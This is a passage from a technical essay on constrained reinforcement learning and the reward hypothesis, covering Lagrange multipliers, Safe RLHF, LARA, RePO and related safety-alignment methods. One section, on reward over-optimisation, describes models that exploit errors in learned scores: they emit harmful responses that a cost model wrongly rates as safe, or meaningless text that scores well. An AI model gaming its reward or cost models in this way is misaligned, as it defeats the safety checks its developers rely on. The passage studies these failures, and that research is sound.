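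Using promised budgets changes the original MDP much more than recording spending does. Szepesvári's claim concerned MDPs with the same states and actions, and this construction changes both. Driving fast with probability 0.2 is now a single action, so a deterministic policy can choose it. The random choice still happens within that action, so the construction does not show that the robot could do without it.

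A promise also depends on what the agent would have done elsewhere, so it isn't a fact about what has happened. If the reward for driving fast in R rose from 6 to 20, the best promise in L would fall from 1 to 0.2, although nothing in L had changed. Two robots with identical histories could therefore need different promises. The budget remains a constraint through the rule that limits how the agent may split it, and the reward only ranks the policies that the rule permits.

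If designers may redefine actions this freely, the reward hypothesis risks becoming trivial. For any goal that gives each policy a numerical score, a designer could make choosing an entire policy the agent's only action and use the score as the reward. Every such goal would then have a scalar reward, including those that earlier sections showed to be inexpressible. The promised-budget construction is more useful because it breaks a long problem into steps that an agent can solve. But anyone who cites it to defend the hypothesis has to explain why splitting budgets is a legitimate action and choosing a whole policy isn't.

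### Putting the multipliers in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the original actions and add the Lagrange multipliers to the state. During training, the agent learns a good policy for every value of the multipliers, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Once the agent is deployed, the primal-dual update rule changes the multipliers after each round, using the average cost $c_k$ in round $k$ and a fixed step size $\eta$. This switches the agent between policies it has already learned.

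Under standard assumptions, they prove that the agent's long-run average costs meet the limits with probability one, and that its expected average reward is within $\eta M^2/2$ of the optimum, where $M$ bounds how far the constrained quantities can be from their limits at any step. The agent meets the limits by continuing to switch between policies, so it never settles on an optimal one.

In the three-region example, the agent had to spend at least a third of its time in each outer region. It alternated between two policies, always leaving an outer region and always staying there. Neither policy meets the requirements alone, but by alternating, the agent spent exactly a third of its time in each outer region. In a larger test, an agent on a continuous map had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met every requirement in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps each.

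An ordinary primal-dual agent can meet the limits in the same way if it keeps learning while it works, but it reacts slowly. In the three-region example, the agent took about 8,000 rounds to change its behaviour after the multiplier reached its critical value. An agent that has already learned a policy for each multiplier can switch immediately.

The multiplier keeps a record of past costs, since unless it reaches zero, it equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the total excess over the limit so far. Sootla and colleagues argue that an agent may as well track its accumulated cost directly, which is easier to interpret as a measure of risk. However, a remaining budget has no effect on the reward until it runs out, while a multiplier gradually increases the penalty for further costs.

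This gradual price can make a scalar reward on the enlarged state express a long-run limit, at least approximately. Suppose the agent earns $r_k-\lambda_k e_k$ in round $k$, where $e_k=c_k-B$ is its excess over the long-run limit $B$, and takes into account that its behaviour will change the multiplier. Squaring the update rule and adding over $K$ rounds, starting from a multiplier of 0, gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lambda_k e_k\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_K^2}{2\eta}-\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}e_k^2.$$

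If the agent exceeds the limit by $e$ per round on average, $\lambda_K$ is at least $\eta K e$, so the first term on the right is at least $\eta K^2e^2/2$. This term grows as $K^2$, while the second term and any extra reward grow only in proportion to $K$. Persistent overspending therefore brings no net gain in the long run.

This does not contradict the result that budgets on expected totals break independence, because the limit here applies to the actual average of each long run. The designer has to accept that change of goal, a small loss of reward that depends on $\eta$, and an update rule that contains the budget. The method also needs enough rounds for underspending in some to offset overspending in others. A robot that makes only one trip, to L or to R, has no later rounds to make up the difference.

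## Constraints in training language models, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot developer who wants helpful responses and few harmful ones can state this goal as a CMDP. The language model is the policy, and users' prompts are the starting states. Each response is a single action, with a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harm. A budget on the expected cost limits the average harm over all prompts.

### Separate scores for help and harm

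Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model that already writes fluent text, and people compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people prefer. If it gives two responses the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. A reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores. The objective includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, partly because the reward model may score unfamiliar kinds of text inaccurately.

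With a single reward model, the people who compare responses have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed plan would be more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to rank responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall judgement.

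The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harm rankings trained a cost model. Rankings alone aren't enough to set a budget, because adding 5 to every cost would leave all the predicted comparisons unchanged. The crowdworkers therefore also labelled each response safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. Training on these labels pushed the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

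Dai and colleagues first wrote the goal as maximising expected reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. They found it hard to guarantee this for every possible response, so they limited the average cost instead and used a primal-dual algorithm.

The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that still drew out harmful responses and added them to the training data. On the test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human evaluations, the model's Elo rating, which is computed from pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

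These results show that the whole procedure worked. To isolate the effect of the constraint, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or of 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4, acting as the judge, still rated those models below the one trained with a changing multiplier.

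### Why the drift penalty removes the tie

In the delivery robot's problem, a fixed multiplier was not enough, because every policy tied at the right value. The drift penalty changes this. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

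which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ and a multiplier $\lambda$, the developer maximises the average over prompts of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The first term is linear in the policy's probabilities, and the second makes the whole expression strictly concave. A strictly concave function has at most one maximum, so two policies can't both be optimal.

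Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best policy explicitly. It is a tilted version of the original model:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)},$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and rearrange:

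$$r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z_\lambda(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\beta\ln Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with the same numbers as the robot's two speeds. A detailed response has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and a cautious one has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. The original model gives the detailed response 80% of the time, and the penalty for departing from that model has weight $\beta = 2$. The best policy's odds of giving the detailed response are $4e^{(6-\lambda)/2}$ to 1. With a budget of 0.5, the right multiplier is 8.77, and the only best policy gives each response half the time. With a budget of 0.2, the multiplier rises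 to 11.55. The multiplier now determines the policy, which it didn't do without the penalty, when it was 6 for every budget between 0 and 1.

As with the entropy bonus, a weak penalty makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the right multipliers for the two budgets are 6.014 and 6.028, and rounding either to 6 would give the original model again.

This result makes the comparison with fixed weights in *Safe RLHF* harder to interpret. In theory, training with the right fixed weight gives the constrained optimum, so a changing multiplier has no advantage beyond finding that weight. The seven weights may have missed it, or the changing multiplier may have helped the neural network train better. The drift penalty also differs slightly in practice. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images and text, includes the penalty in both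 the reward and the cost and divides the combined score by $1+\lambda$. A larger multiplier therefore also strengthens the drift penalty relative to the original reward.

### Whether this rescues scalar reward

A defender of the reward hypothesis could point out that one fixed multiplier now has the constrained optimum as its only solution. But the quantity that the model maximises is not the expected total of an ordinary reward. Per response, the drift penalty is

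$$\beta\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\beta\ln\pi_0(y\mid x).$$

The $\pi_0$ term is a fixed number for each response, so it could be part of an ordinary reward. The $\pi$ term depends on the policy itself and acts as the entropy bonus that stabilised learning in simulated control.

The penalty also breaks the independence axiom. It makes the objective strictly concave, so an even mixture of two different policies with equal scores is better than either. Even without a safety budget, then, the objective of standard RLHF does not fit the literal form of Sutton's hypothesis. This is weak evidence about developers' goals, because they mostly use the penalty as a training device and don't usually want varied responses, or closeness to an earlier model, for their own sake.

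Without the penalty, the tie returns and is easy to overlook. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a constrained problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the multipliers from a set, and state that the game is equivalent to the constrained problem if the set contains an optimal multiplier. For the delivery robot, a set containing only the multiplier 6 would meet this condition, yet always driving fast would count as a solution. The large sets that Liu and colleagues suggest as an example avoid this because they include multipliers above and below 6.

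### Finding the multiplier without retraining

Because the best policy for each multiplier has an explicit formula, the dual problem has only one unknown. With a budget $B$, the dual function is

$$d(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\ln Z_\lambda(x)\right]+\lambda B.$$

The slope of the dual function with respect to the multiplier $\lambda$ is the budget $B$ minus the expected cost of $\pi_\lambda$. Its second derivative is the average variance of the cost under $\pi_\lambda$, divided by $\beta$. A variance is never negative, so the slope never falls as the multiplier rises. Binary search can therefore find the multiplier at which the slope is zero and the expected cost equals the budget. If the expected cost is already within the budget at $\lambda = 0$, the optimal multiplier is zero.

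Chittepu and colleagues use this to make a model safer without changing it. Their method, LARA, estimates the dual function from 2,000 prompts and 20 responses to each. To allow for sampling error, it repeats the estimate on 10,000 random resamples of the data and picks a multiplier near the top of the resulting range. This takes about two minutes. When a user sends a prompt, the model generates 20 responses, and LARA returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$.

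This selection rule, known as best-of-$N$, only approximates the tilted distribution, because it always takes the highest-scoring response instead of sampling. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B, the average cost (where negative values count as safe) still stayed close to the budget wherever the budget was binding.

| Budget | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
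| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Infeasible |

The multiplier rises steeply near −4.5 because LARA can select only from responses the original model already gives. A developer who needs a lower cost has to change the model.

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 prompts, using separate reward and cost models to score the responses. LARA best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. LARA can also guide a model word by word, but these versions did worse, and the theory no longer guarantees that they stay within the budget. Two of the three word-by-word methods relied on unreliable scores for unfinished responses.

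With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Safe RLHF again came first, but best-of-20 scored about the same whether the multiplier was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the similar scores to the judge. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges, so both may have measured overall quality. This is plausible, but a less favourable possibility is that the multiplier mostly changed features of the text that learned cost models detect and other judges don't. Human ratings could help decide between the two explanations.

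The right multiplier also depends on the mix of prompts, just as the best policy in a CMDP depends on where the agent starts. If dangerous prompts are more common among users than in the calibration set, the average cost may exceed the budget.

### Getting the last model right

Even with the drift penalty, a primal-dual algorithm may oscillate. The objective is strictly concave in the policy but only linear in the multiplier, so large steps can make the policy and multiplier repeatedly overshoot the solution.

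*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) applies the optimistic updates described earlier to RLHF. When the algorithm can set every response's probability directly, the final policy and multiplier converge to the optimum, and a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies the constraints by some margin, that scores are bounded, and that the original model gives every response at least some minimum probability. For a neural network, the guarantee is weaker and requires further assumptions. The final policy is then near the best one the network can represent, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

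Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses, which have rewards of 1 and 0. The constraint allows the first at most 30% of the time. The original model already gives it 30% of the time, so the best policy is to leave the model unchanged. The best multiplier is 1, at which the two responses have equal combined scores and only the drift penalty holds the policy in place. With $\beta$ at 0.05 and steps of 0.6, the ordinary algorithm kept oscillating while the optimistic one converged. The ordinary algorithm would also settle near the solution if the multiplier moved in steps of 0.1.

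They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts, again choosing large steps that would destabilise the ordinary method. The optimistic version satisfied the safety constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. This is evidence that optimistic updates protect against badly chosen step sizes, but it doesn't show that they outperform a well-tuned ordinary method. The experiment also departs from the theorem because only the multiplier's update was optimistic, while the policy used standard PPO. Moskovitz and colleagues had shown that making only one side optimistic can fail in general CMDPs, though their result concerned problems without a drift penalty.

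### Safe responses that pay for harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets a developer offset harm to one user with extra caution towards another. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a budget of 0, but the second response is unsafe.

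Peng and colleagues prevent this by replacing each cost $c$ with $\max(c,0)$. The two responses then have costs of 0 and 5, and the average is within a budget of 0 only if practically every response is safe. No policy can have an average strictly below 0, so Slater's condition fails and the usual duality argument may not hold. Their algorithm therefore uses a penalty that grows with the average violation, never decreases, and is capped at a fixed value. During training, the algorithm scores every response on helpfulness and applies the penalty only to unsafe ones.

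They compared this method, RePO, with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains directly on people's comparisons in separate stages for safety and helpfulness. They used different sets of prompts for the cost model and GPT-4 evaluations, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
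| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

On Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF easily met the limit on average cost, yet almost a quarter of the model's responses were unsafe by the cost model's standard. RePO reduced that share to under 9%. It also slightly raised the helpfulness scores of both starting models, while Safe RLHF lowered them.

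RePO still doesn't make every response safe. A standard language model can't guarantee that exactly, because it gives every possible response at least a tiny probability. The penalty for unsafe responses would therefore keep growing if it weren't capped. Once it reaches the cap, RePO maximises helpfulness minus the usual drift penalty and a large fixed penalty for unsafe responses. So a limit on each response, like the limits on individual runs in the previous section, fits scalar reward much better than a limit on the average does.

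In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training example its own multiplier. In their safety task, the model must stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model. It must also refuse each harmful prompt with at least a set probability, and each harmless prompt with at most a set probability. The limit on refusing harmless prompts prevents the model from becoming safe by refusing everything. A prompt that the model handles badly accumulates a larger multiplier, so it counts for more in training, whereas a single average multiplier gives all prompts the same weight.

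Some of these requirements may conflict or come from mislabelled examples. Hounie and colleagues let the algorithm loosen individual limits, with a penalty proportional to the square of the loosening, so one large violation is penalised more than several small ones with the same total. In their tests, the method reduced the worst violations while largely preserving performance. But the multipliers apply only to training examples, so the safety of responses to new prompts depends on how well the model generalises.

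Another weakness of Safe RLHF is that a developer who estimates the average cost from a sample may wrongly conclude that it is within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to guarantee with high probability that the trained model satisfies the limit. This makes the limit on average cost more reliable, but safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

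### When the scores stop meaning what they should

All these methods rely on learned scores, and a model can learn to exploit errors in those scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained against an imperfect reward model and measured the results with a better one. The better model's score could fall later in training, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that the drift penalty alone does not prevent it. One reason is that reward models pick up accidental correlations. If people happened to prefer longer responses, for example, the reward model might reward length itself.

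A constraint can set the point at which the algorithm stops raising the reward model's score. Moskovitz and other researchers proposed this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with a single reward model. The developer first trains models without a drift penalty and plots a trusted measure of quality against the reward model's score. The score at which true quality peaks is called the proxy point. The developer then trains a new model with reaching that score as the constraint and closeness to the original model as the quantity to maximise.

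With one reward model, constraining the score produces the same kind of policy as ordinary RLHF. If the multiplier on the score is $\lambda$, the solution is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$, which is the RLHF solution with $\beta=1/\lambda$. The constraint's practical advantage is that it sets the strength of the drift penalty automatically. Its main disadvantage is that the developer needs a trusted measure of quality to find the proxy point, and developers usually train a reward model because they lack such a measure.

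A safety budget has the same vulnerability. In the third round of *Safe RLHF*, the cost model correctly classified about 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. An algorithm searching for the most helpful response within a cost limit tends to find harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, because these can be more helpful than a refusal. Tightening the budget may not remove these responses. Peng and colleagues warn that models can learn to produce meaningless text that scores well, and they scale the reward and cost terms to reduce this risk. Evaluating the final model with the same cost model that trained it, as Li and colleagues do, can't reveal such failures.

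### Written rules and constraints in training

Developers can also write an absolute prohibition, such as a rule that a model must never help anyone make a biological weapon. A written rule is not a constraint in the CMDP sense. It may guide the people who label responses or be part of the text given to the model, while the training objective remains a single score. Even when the wording is absolute, how reliably the model follows the rule depends on what it learned.

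A constraint in the training objective does not necessarily prohibit anything absolutely. Safe RLHF explicitly constrains average harm, which still permits some harmful responses, and its multiplier gives harm a finite weight relative to helpfulness at each point in training. A true prohibition would require either a limit on every response or strict priority for safety over helpfulness, along with a reliable way to recognise violations. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model responds. A filter that blocks responses acts on each one individually rather than on an average, though it can also make mistakes.

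Large companies' published accounts of their early methods describe something closer to weighted scores than to budgets. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Anthropic's work on its models describe using prompts designed to provoke harmful responses during RLHF. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of scoring different properties with separate models, an approach that requires developers to adjust the weights by hand. Most experiments with explicit constraints have used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues used one with only 70 million. These experiments are weak evidence about how well constraints would work in the largest models.

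Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that developers should use constraints or strict priorities for requirements that must not be traded off against others. Like Vamplew and colleagues, they object that a high score on one objective in a weighted sum can hide a serious violation of another.

One study tested four models on 91 difficult prompts, in which objectives conflicted, affected groups disagreed or important information was missing. In one example, a security expert asks for code to analyse a vulnerability, and a good response might first ask whether the expert has authorisation. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty well, and 27.2% did so at least partly. These failures show that a single score for the final response can miss something important. A cost model that scores only the final response would miss the same thing, so the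 failures aren't evidence that a budget would do better.
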